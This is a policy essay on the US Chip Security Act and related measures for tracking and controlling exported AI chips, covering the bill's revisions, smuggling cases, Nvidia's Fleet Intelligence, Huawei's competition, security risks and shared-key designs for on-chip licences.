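Cotton's Senate bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before they were exported or transferred within a foreign country. Companies could have used any software, firmware, hardware or physical method that was feasible when the law took effect, so they would not have had to wait for a new generation of chips. Licensed exporters would also have had to tell BIS, the export-control agency, if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

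In a more ambitious second stage, the Commerce and Defense departments would have had a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" (another name for usage verification) and ways to "modify the functionality" of chips acquired illegally. The second phrase is broad enough to include a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. If the secretary judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, Commerce would have had to make them compulsory within two years of finishing the study. The first version would therefore have given one official the power to require usage verification or kill switches, though it did not require them itself.

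### How the bill changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days to meet the first deadline. An August draft amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have added the measure to that year's defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions and compares them with the 2025 text. Huizenga revised it again in a proposed addition to the next defence bill, dated 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

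| | May 2025 | March 2026 (committee) | June 2026 (amendment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted it to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require such reports |
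| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year, and Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate | Study within two years, and Commerce may then require them | As in March |

The 2026 versions also accept more kinds of evidence, and the June text lists three. A company can arrange regular audits or inventories where the chips are supposed to be, use timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server, or provide an "attestation". In the bill, an attestation is a company's periodic statement that it can account for all its chips, not the signed reply that a chip produces. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to a company that does, or satisfy Commerce that it is reliable. It must also keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could probably qualify, but a server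 maker that sells its machines to a Malaysian customer probably could not, because it gives up control on delivery.

Commerce could choose among these methods, accept others, and set different requirements for different regions or companies. A chip might therefore be exported under the Act without any new function on it.

The June text also provides that nothing in the measure may be "construed to direct" the secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause also covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware and mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. It offers buyers less reassurance than an outright ban would. The Act would not oblige Commerce to order a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce to order one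 under some other law, and the next few lines preserve the department's other enforcement powers.

The June text omits both of the 2025 studies that pointed towards stronger controls, one on verifying workloads and the other on modifying smuggled chips. Commerce would still have to examine "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and it could make improvements compulsory later. Workload verification could return that way, but only if a future secretary chose it.

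The reporting duty changed in two ways. In 2025 a company had to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong. Under the committee's version, it would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. That is much stricter, because a chip on a slow connection can fail a location check without having moved. The June amendment then let Commerce decide whether to impose the duty at all.

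Under the June timetable, Commerce would recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days, publish a draft rule within 270 and finish the rule within a year. If the Act becomes law in December 2026, the first requirements could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger ones might not take effect until about the end of 2030. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and could not be fixed with its other powers over foreign chips. The rules would cover only chips designed or marketed for data centres and would not apply inside the United States.

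Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, thinks the result is too weak and objects to the longer deadlines. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. The word does not rule out surprise visits, though, so Commerce could still order them. Rehman also wants Commerce to be required to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user. All the versions allow such a register but none requires it, although BIS would need one to notice that a switched-off chip was missing.

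### Smuggling and the case for tracking

Supporters rely mainly on smuggling cases. The largest is the Super Micro prosecution of March 2026, which concerns about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to change the labels on the dummy servers that hid their scheme. It also cites a case announced on 25 March, in which prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is over $280,000 each, closer to the price of a server than a chip, so the 600 items were probably servers.

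The Super Micro case supports some of the bill's methods more than others. The dummies could not have answered a landmark's timed messages, but they could fool an auditor who looked only at labels. Commerce may accept any of the methods, so the Act could in principle become law and still require only the kind of inspection that the defendants allegedly fooled.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to advance the Chip Security Act the day after the 25 March announcement. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the bill would carry out part of President Trump's AI Action Plan by introducing location verification. FDD Action, an advocacy group,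 had urged members in its *Action Alert* (2026) to vote for the bill as a bipartisan measure to detect and prevent smuggling.

Supporters also argue that location checks could help exporters, because officials who can tell where chips are have less reason to refuse sales to countries such as Malaysia out of fear that the chips will be sent on to other countries. The 2025 text stated this hope, and both it and the June 2026 text call for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Because these would only be recommendations, a chipmaker would have to accept the checks first and trust the government to relax the rules afterwards.

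### Feasibility, security and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the mandates "potentially infeasible". This objection was stronger against the 2025 deadline of 180 days than against the 2026 versions, which allow a year and accept audits, a method businesses already use. The industry still had a reasonable point about scale, because the H100 demonstration had not shown that location checks would work on very large numbers of chips in many countries.

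Security groups fear that the mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities. A location check needs software or firmware that answers outside messages, and a mistake in it could give an attacker a way in. The check also produces records, and a register of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, as the FBI's surveillance records were. The bill's drafters accepted that the risk was real, since every version tells Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities. An audit adds no code to the chip, so this objection applies mainly to electronic methods, although auditors' records can also leak.

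The cost to the government would be small. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate by Congress's budget office, projects that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. CBO also found that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. That finding covers only the cost of giving Commerce information when it asks, so it does not show that chipmakers can easily afford the bill. CBO did not count the cost of the security mechanisms themselves because companies have no right to an export licence, so the law does not treat conditions on a licence as a mandate.

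Opposition continued in the autumn. In November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, called for a defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA) free of provisions that would harm the AI chip industry.

### China's backdoor inquiry

The bill caused trouble for Nvidia in China before either chamber had voted on it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had restricted the H20 in April and had just agreed to let Nvidia sell it again. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down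 remotely.

Nvidia answered on 5 August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He denied that Nvidia's chips had any of these and argued that they never should. He cited the Clipper chip as an example of how built-in access creates a central weakness that attackers can exploit. He also rejected a comparison with "find my phone", because a phone's owner chooses whether to use it.

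Reber needed his post to convince Beijing that the chips were safe to buy and Washington that it should not make them less safe. The Clipper comparison fits a kill switch quite well, because in both cases an outsider has power over equipment that someone else owns. It fits a location check less well, because a location check gives nobody access to the chip's data. Reber's post was mostly about kill switches and backdoors, and by 2026 the House drafters were also distancing themselves from them.

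Sales of the H20 did not recover. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, after Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chip. The inquiry probably contributed, but Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare gave it a convenient reason to tell them to. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. It is therefore hard to tell how many sales, if any, Nvidia lost because of the talk of tracking.

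More than a year later, Nvidia was doing little better at selling advanced chips in China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the company had stopped selling the H200, a stronger chip that the US government allows into China case by case, and had told investors not to expect revenue from the country. It still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

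### Renting chips from abroad

Location checks can't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department acted on this without waiting for Congress. Its new rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The rule matters especially to Nvidia's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

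An interim final rule is binding once it takes effect, though the agency can revise it later. This one regulates who may use the computing power, which comes closer to regulating usage than anything in the Chip Security Act. But it works like an ordinary export control, so officials have to rely on the data centre's records, and a Chinese company that rents through a front company in a third country could be hard to spot.

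*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had recently left his post as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had returned by the end of November, when Nvidia announced a change of its own.

### Nvidia comes round to tracking

Nvidia had been moving towards tracking for about a year. In December 2025 it introduced the optional monitoring software that became Fleet Intelligence. This was consistent with Reber's post, in which he objected to controls that owners could not refuse.

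Nvidia was apparently less sceptical in private than the industry was in public. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, wrote on 12 November 2026 that the company had privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. This is Foster's account of a private conversation, and he is one of the bill's two leading sponsors in the House, but it is consistent with what Nvidia was building. The account weakens the argument about feasibility, but it doesn't show that Nvidia's other objections were insincere, because a company can believe something is possible and still oppose a law that makes it compulsory.

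Monitoring started to become less voluntary that same month. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, unlike giants such as Amazon, which offer many kinds of computing.

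Nvidia now says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Its earlier descriptions included monitoring and attestation but no location check. The announcement doesn't explain how the new function works. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and that, according to CSET, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

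The policy leaves many chips out. It does not mention American cloud companies' data centres abroad, or foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, about as many as smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 alone. Nvidia can extend or drop the requirement. It may stop selling to a customer who evades it, even if the customer has broken no law. Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips were still there.

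The announcement went beyond tracking. Nvidia promised to apply the remote-access rule worldwide and backed a law to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It also created the post of chief compliance officer and a national security team that reports to Huang.

Nvidia had several reasons to change its mind. Congress was close to imposing tracking anyway, and a company with its own working system can hope that officials will accept it in place of something more burdensome. Nvidia also had less to lose in China than when Reber wrote his post, since its sales of advanced chips there had nearly ended. The Senate was also investigating the company. Three days after the announcement, Huang told senators that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, although in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

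According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks reminded Huang at the same hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill on chip exports, and asked how the company could now be in favour. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

### The defence bill

Few technology bills pass Congress alone, so their sponsors often attach them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 congressional leaders moved to add three measures on chip exports to the bill, including the Chip Security Act. The Chinese government objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

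The two chambers then had to agree on one text, and the chip measures also needed the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He approved them on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support. According to Faisal, the measures needed no further approvals after Scott's. Bloomberg reported that the full package could appear within days.

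The other two measures would tighten the limits on what China can buy. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies selling Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including ASML's. The Chip Security Act would help officials detect when someone evades these limits. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

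Both chambers still had to pass the final text and the president had to sign it, so late changes were possible. In 2025 Nvidia, backed by the White House, successfully lobbied to remove Banks's Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. A repeat looked less likely in 2026 because Nvidia was now publicly offering to work with Congress on smuggling.

### What applies in December 2026

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it requires |
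|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced AI chips | Law since October 2022 | Sellers need a licence for China and certain other destinations |
| Remote-access rule | Law since 19 November 2026 | A licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |
| Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the US | Nvidia's policy, with no start date | Customers must use a tool that can verify a chip's identity and location |
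| Chip Security Act | Bill, due to go into the defence bill | Commerce would require audits, company attestations, location checks or similar evidence for exported chips |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bill, due to go into the defence bill | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |

No US law yet requires a chip to report its location, and none of the measures in the table requires usage verification or an on-chip licence. Fleet Intelligence's telemetry comes closest to checking usage, but Nvidia presents it as a way to help the owner and does not use it to decide what the owner may run. The negotiators could still change the Chip Security Act, though Faisal mentions only location tracking and inventory monitoring when describing the version they agreed on.

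## Where does the comparison between protocols and chips hold, and where does it break?

Huawei had to avoid a veto from any of the ITU-T's 193 member states, and thousands of network operators would then have had to install New IP. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act need a majority in Congress, the president's signature and the compliance of a few chip companies. This difference is reason enough to doubt that protocols are a good guide to chips. But critics of chip controls repeat arguments from the protocol fights. They say buyers will choose other products, the world will split into incompatible systems, the controls will endanger hardware owners, and governments will find new uses for the controls.

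### Will buyers go elsewhere?

Mueller and Yoo call the difficulty of replacing the internet's common foundation "nearly insurmountable". An operator that ignored New IP would have lost almost nothing, because IP already worked and everyone else used it. But a company that refuses an Nvidia chip with a location check has to find another chip, so the argument about adoption applies to chips only if the alternatives are good enough and plentiful enough.

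Chinese-made AI chips already sell well in China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators to Chinese data centres, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market and Cambricon 5%. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the company's share was about 95% before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

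IDC measures market share by number of chips, not computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34% share, and Nvidia has sold chips with very different computing power in China. One was the H20, which the American think tank CFR describes as a degraded H200. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Levi Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese chips had taken more than half the market, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

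Chinese buyers left Nvidia because American export rules cut off the supply and Beijing then steered them towards Chinese chips, not because of on-chip controls, which no law yet requires. The figures show that customers will switch under enough pressure, but not that a location check would be enough.

Huawei is also looking for customers abroad. It was reportedly preparing to launch its AI chips in South Korea in late 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*) and considering Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Malaysia was evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C for a $494 million national AI project intended to keep the country's data under its own control, but as of September the government had not announced a supplier (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for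 MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Malaysia was considering the chips despite an American warning about them (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*).

Huawei struggles to make enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The table gives the main figures behind this estimate. An "H100 equivalent" is the theoretical processing power of one Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022.

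| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10^15 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 × 10^15 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | 4 terabytes per second (950DT version) | 8 terabytes per second |
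| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

At these prices, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei, but the same memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate an answer, so some buyers who only want to run finished models may find Huawei's chips decent value. Buyers who want to train new models will have a harder time. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

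Huawei can't easily increase production because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower type. The stockpile will probably run out this year. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

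A giant cloud company therefore can't replace Nvidia with Huawei this decade, even if it objects to location checks. A small buyer may be able to. At $20,000 a chip, Malaysia's entire budget would buy fewer than 25,000 chips, which is under 2% of Huawei's output for the year. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told lawmakers in 2025 not to take too much comfort from China's low production because "they have global ambitions" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Chip controls are unlikely to fail for lack of adopters, as New IP probably would have, but they could drive some of the governments that care most about independence away from Nvidia.

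### Would a split market do as much harm as a split network?

The IETF warned that replacing IP would create network islands. Islands make a network less valuable because its value lies in the people each user can reach. Among n users there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 people can make 499,500 connections. If the network splits into two islands of 500 with no gateway between them, each island allows 124,750 connections, or 249,500 in total. The split removes about half the possible connections, even though everyone's computer still works.

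The chip market is already splitting too. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips using a set of tools called CUDA, while Huawei's chips use a newer, less reliable set called CANN. Geopolitechs, a website on technology and geopolitics, predicts that China could remain closed to Nvidia even if Washington relaxed its controls, because developers would by then be locked into Chinese software. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, the problems they find help Huawei improve its chips and software, and the improvements attract more users. This process is still at an early stage. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can, but a compulsory on-chip control would give them another reason not to.

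But chips need to work together only inside a data centre. Nvidia links 72 of them in a rack so that each can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, and the speed drops to about 100 once data leaves the rack. Huawei links 384 chips in a similar way and plans systems of 8,192. The owner of such a system has to buy all its chips from one maker. Another data centre can use a different maker's chips and still serve the same customers over the internet, and those customers don't need to know which chips it uses.

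AI models can also move between the two sides, because engineers can adapt the software to run a model's weights on a different chip. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) that Huawei and Cambricon chips had begun to run powerful Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and that developers had begun to train a few on Chinese chips.

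Duplicating the chip designs would be fairly cheap. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre generation of manufacturing. Spread over 1.5 million chips, $500 million is about $330 each, less than 2% of the price assumed for Huawei's best chip. The bigger drawbacks are probably that engineers would have to maintain the software twice and that Chinese buyers would use weaker hardware. That hardware is weaker mainly because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, so it would still be weaker even if nobody put a control on a chip.

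A split would affect the governments that impose chip controls differently, because their controls would not cover the other side's chips. For now, those chips would provide only a small share of computing power. Nvidia accounts for about 96% of the computing power in its and Huawei's combined chip output in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But American officials worry most about computing in China, where Huawei already ships nearly as many chips as Nvidia.

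### What could an official or a thief do with each control?

In 2000 the internet's engineers argued that a wiretap function makes a network less secure even when unused, and intruders in Athens later used one to listen to ministers' calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, applies this argument to chips and itself draws the comparison with Clipper. Writing about the first version of the Chip Security Act, it warned that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and to allies, so an enemy who found a flaw in the location function could learn where sensitive government and military systems were. If the function could also disable chips, an attacker might shut down hospitals or other critical services. Flaws in old chips would remain for as long as people used them.

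The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives three reasons why the comparison with Clipper fails: a location check needs no new hardware, it cannot read any data, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme. The second reason is much stronger than the others, because a location check reveals far less than a wiretap. The first is weak because attackers often exploit software, although a maker can at least repair software after sale. The third depends on the rules Commerce eventually writes.

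The CAIS Action Fund also says that the chip's owner would control the location software. This should reassure honest owners, but a smuggler who owned the chip could switch the software off. Officials would then have to treat any chip that doesn't report its location as suspicious, including some that belong to honest owners.

Usage verification and on-chip licences create greater risks than location checks. The table ranks the three from least to most dangerous by what someone could do with them.

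| Control | Misuse by whoever runs it | Theft or hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Map foreign data centres, or accuse an honest owner whose chip replies slowly | Steal the map, or use a copied chip key to fake a location |
| Usage verification | Learn when and how much a company trains its models | Steal the same secrets, and in some designs perhaps the model itself |
| On-chip licence | Stop a company's or a country's chips by refusing to renew | License smuggled chips with stolen keys, or stop honest owners' chips by blocking renewals |

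Location verification ranks lowest because commercial data centres are large buildings that are hard to hide. Military ones are a partial exception, since a rival could learn a good deal from their chip counts. The timing signal would reveal less because it gives only a rough area.

Usage verification could reveal business secrets even if it measured only electrical power, because power patterns can show when a company is training a model. A FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be a more valuable target, since an attacker who took it over might be able to copy a model's weights. An AI company might consider the theft of its weights worse than having its chips stop for a few days, so the order of the last two rows depends partly on who owns the chips.

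On-chip licences rank highest here because hospitals, banks and governments could all depend on chips that somebody else can stop. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that attackers could make every American chip useless. That concern applies more to a remote off-switch than to the licence Petrie designed, which has no "off" signal to steal. An attacker would have to stop new licences from reaching the chips.

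The issuer could stop the chips much more easily by refusing to renew their licences, which would last only days. A government in a trade dispute with an ally could do this without breaking into anything. Protecting the keys better would not help, because the danger would come from the people entitled to use them.

### Do controls acquire new purposes?

The American telecoms regulator extended CALEA, the country's wiretapping law, to broadband providers, but the law's exemption for messages that a carrier can't decrypt has lasted more than thirty years. The exemption may have lasted because reinterpreting which companies the law covers doesn't give a carrier a key it never had.

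Chip controls have already begun to expand. American export rules first covered sales of chips and now also cover renting them out from data centres abroad. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence went from an optional monitoring tool to a compulsory location check for some foreign customers within a year. Nvidia made this change without an Act of Congress, so a limit in the Chip Security Act would not have prevented it.

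The Act itself has mostly moved in the other direction. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives ended its list of acceptable methods with "various other mechanisms" that the secretary of commerce might choose. In March 2026 Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, objected in Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the bill raised the possibility of compulsory "workload verification methods". He thought even a hint of this would worry foreign customers. By June the drafters had removed the study of workload verification and added the clause about kill switches. Critics narrowed the bill while Congress was still writing it, probably the easiest time to do so.

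Other controls have also shrunk or disappeared. Congress forbade compulsory seat-belt interlocks within about a year of their introduction, and Nvidia removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining when Ethereum no longer needed miners. In both cases, the people affected were numerous or paying customers, and they could complain to someone who wanted their votes or money. Foreign owners of AI chips are Nvidia's customers, but they can't vote in congressional elections.

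The Act's clause on kill switches stops short of a ban, although the CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. A ban written into the law would prevent Commerce from ordering a kill switch, let a company that received such an order challenge it in court, and require lawmakers who wanted a kill switch to vote for it in public.

A later Congress could repeal even a real ban. The ban would not stop a chipmaker from adding its own kill switch unless it also covered companies, and it would not stop a foreign government from ordering data centres on its own territory to use one. It would not stop a hacker either. Supporters expect location checks to arrive as a software update, so buyers may also wonder what the next update will contain. Petrie thought new firmware could add licensing to existing chips within about a year, so the technical step from locating a chip to limiting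 it may be fairly short.

### Is the United States being inconsistent?

For years the American government presented the internet as a force for freedom that no state could control. Mueller and Yoo recall that President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. In 2025 the House select committee on China condemned New IP as a plan for mass surveillance. In March 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised a bill to track American chips around the world.

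Chinese state media have made a version of this charge. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, grouped the Chip Security Act with Clipper and PRISM, an American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. It wrongly says that the government wanted Clipper in all electronic devices, when the plan was for voluntary use in communications equipment. But the American government did seek access to private communications through both Clipper and PRISM.

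The protocol fights also show that the United States never opposed built-in control on principle. In the 1990s it promoted the Clipper chip and required telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, while American engineers at the IETF argued against both. It has usually accepted controls it would hold itself and opposed those that other governments would hold. Tracking chips is therefore less of a reversal than it looks, though this is unlikely to reassure foreign buyers.

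Supporters of chip controls can reply that a chip is a traded good, while a protocol carries people's speech. A country may set conditions on what it sells abroad, and the buyer may refuse them. New IP would have put traceable addresses on the messages of people who had not agreed to it. The CAIS Action Fund makes part of this argument when it says the Act checks where chips are, not what they compute. The argument works well for location checks. It works less well for usage verification, which might reveal what a news organisation or a political party was doing with a model, and for a licence that could stop them from doing it.

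The history of WAPI complicates this reply. Wi-Fi equipment was a traded good too, yet American officials objected when China required it to include a particular security function. They objected partly to the forced transfer of technology, which American chip controls would not involve. Still, the United States now wants to set conditions on the chips it sells, much as China did on the equipment it bought.

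Oversight is another difference between the chip proposals and Huawei's protocol plan. Congress debates the Chip Security Act in public and has rewritten it in response to criticism. Under the version that the CAIS Action Fund describes, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering, and the government would send Congress unclassified reports. By contrast, Huawei put its plan for tracing packets in a document that only ITU members could read, and the Chinese police can demand a user's name from a provider. But American oversight protects Americans best, because they elect Congress and can punish it for going too far.

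A company in Kuala Lumpur would pay for the chips, risk a faulty location function and depend on American officials to interpret a slow reply to a location check fairly. CSIS compares this with the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying it, partly because they fear American control through its software. Cost was another reason, so the case shows only that allies take such fears seriously. CSIS expects European and Israeli chipmakers to benefit if buyers come to distrust American chips, though those companies would probably still need TSMC to make their most advanced designs.

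Much of the evidence about foreign buyers comes from Americans with a stake in the argument. Flynn, whose organisation represents the industry, predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free" and says allies' current worries about American technology are unfounded. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees little difference between fears of backdoors and fears of tracking, because it could lose customers abroad over either. This evidence doesn't show how many buyers would leave.

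Supporters can also reply that a foreign buyer, such as a Malaysian company, might have to choose between a tracked American chip and no American chip at all. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects verification to let American companies sell AI technology much more widely. Buyers would have to trust Washington to keep allowing those sales in return for location checks. Choosing Huawei to avoid American tracking would also require trust, because Huawei is subject to Chinese law and once proposed a way for one network to have senders on another cut off.

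## Could chip controls be made that buyers and rival states would trust?

Better design could reduce how much a foreign buyer of AI chips has to trust the US or Chinese government. A lot depends on who holds the secret keys and who can change the rules. These are often the same people, because whoever can sign a chip's firmware can change what the chip does.

### Four possible keyholders

Today, the chip's maker usually holds the keys. Nvidia's chips sign their attestation statements with certificates that Nvidia vouches for, and Nvidia also produces the reference values that its service uses to judge whether firmware is genuine. This arrangement lets the company fix a flaw in many chips with one update. It also carries the same danger as in the car industry, where manufacturers control the signing of their software. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in vehicles, warns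 that someone who obtained the signing keys could spread malicious software with valid signatures across a whole fleet.

A chipmaker also answers to its own government. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence will supply evidence for US export-control audits. A buyer who trusts Nvidia's engineers therefore still has to decide whether to trust the US government.

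A government could also run the controls itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes on-chip licences issued by the company that provides the computing power, to supplement states' export controls. One government can operate such a system without anyone else's agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the main FlexHEG paper, accepts that a control can enforce one country's export rules even if other countries distrust it, but recommends openness because it would help trade. Splitting the key within a single government, as Clipper's designers did, does little to reassure foreigners.

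The chips' owner could hold the keys instead. An AI company might lock its own chips so that they could not train any model above a certain size for six months, to reassure a rival that had promised the same. This would not stop smugglers, who would not lock their own chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the think tank RAND, describes a compromise for on-chip licences. The country under inspection would approve its own licences, using a small number of known chips, while an outside inspector monitored all communication with those chips. The inspector would learn of every licence but could not refuse any.

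### Three signatures out of five

Several states could share the signing keys so that none of them could change the rules alone. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a common method, in which a device accepts new rules only if a set number of authorised people have signed them.

Suppose the keyholders are the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller countries, and that an update needs three signatures. The factory stores all five public keys in each chip's guarantee processor, the second processor in a FlexHEG, which checks the AI chip's work. The keyholders circulate a file of new rules, and each one that agrees signs a digital fingerprint of the file with its own secret key. The guarantee processor installs the rules if at least three signatures are valid. The file can travel by any route, because the signatures will not match if anyone alters it.

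If India is absent, any three of the other four members can still pass an update. If the EU is absent too, the remaining three must all agree, so any one of them can block it. A hostile member acting alone can neither pass an update nor block it. When an update needs k signatures out of n, blocking it takes n − k + 1 members, here three.

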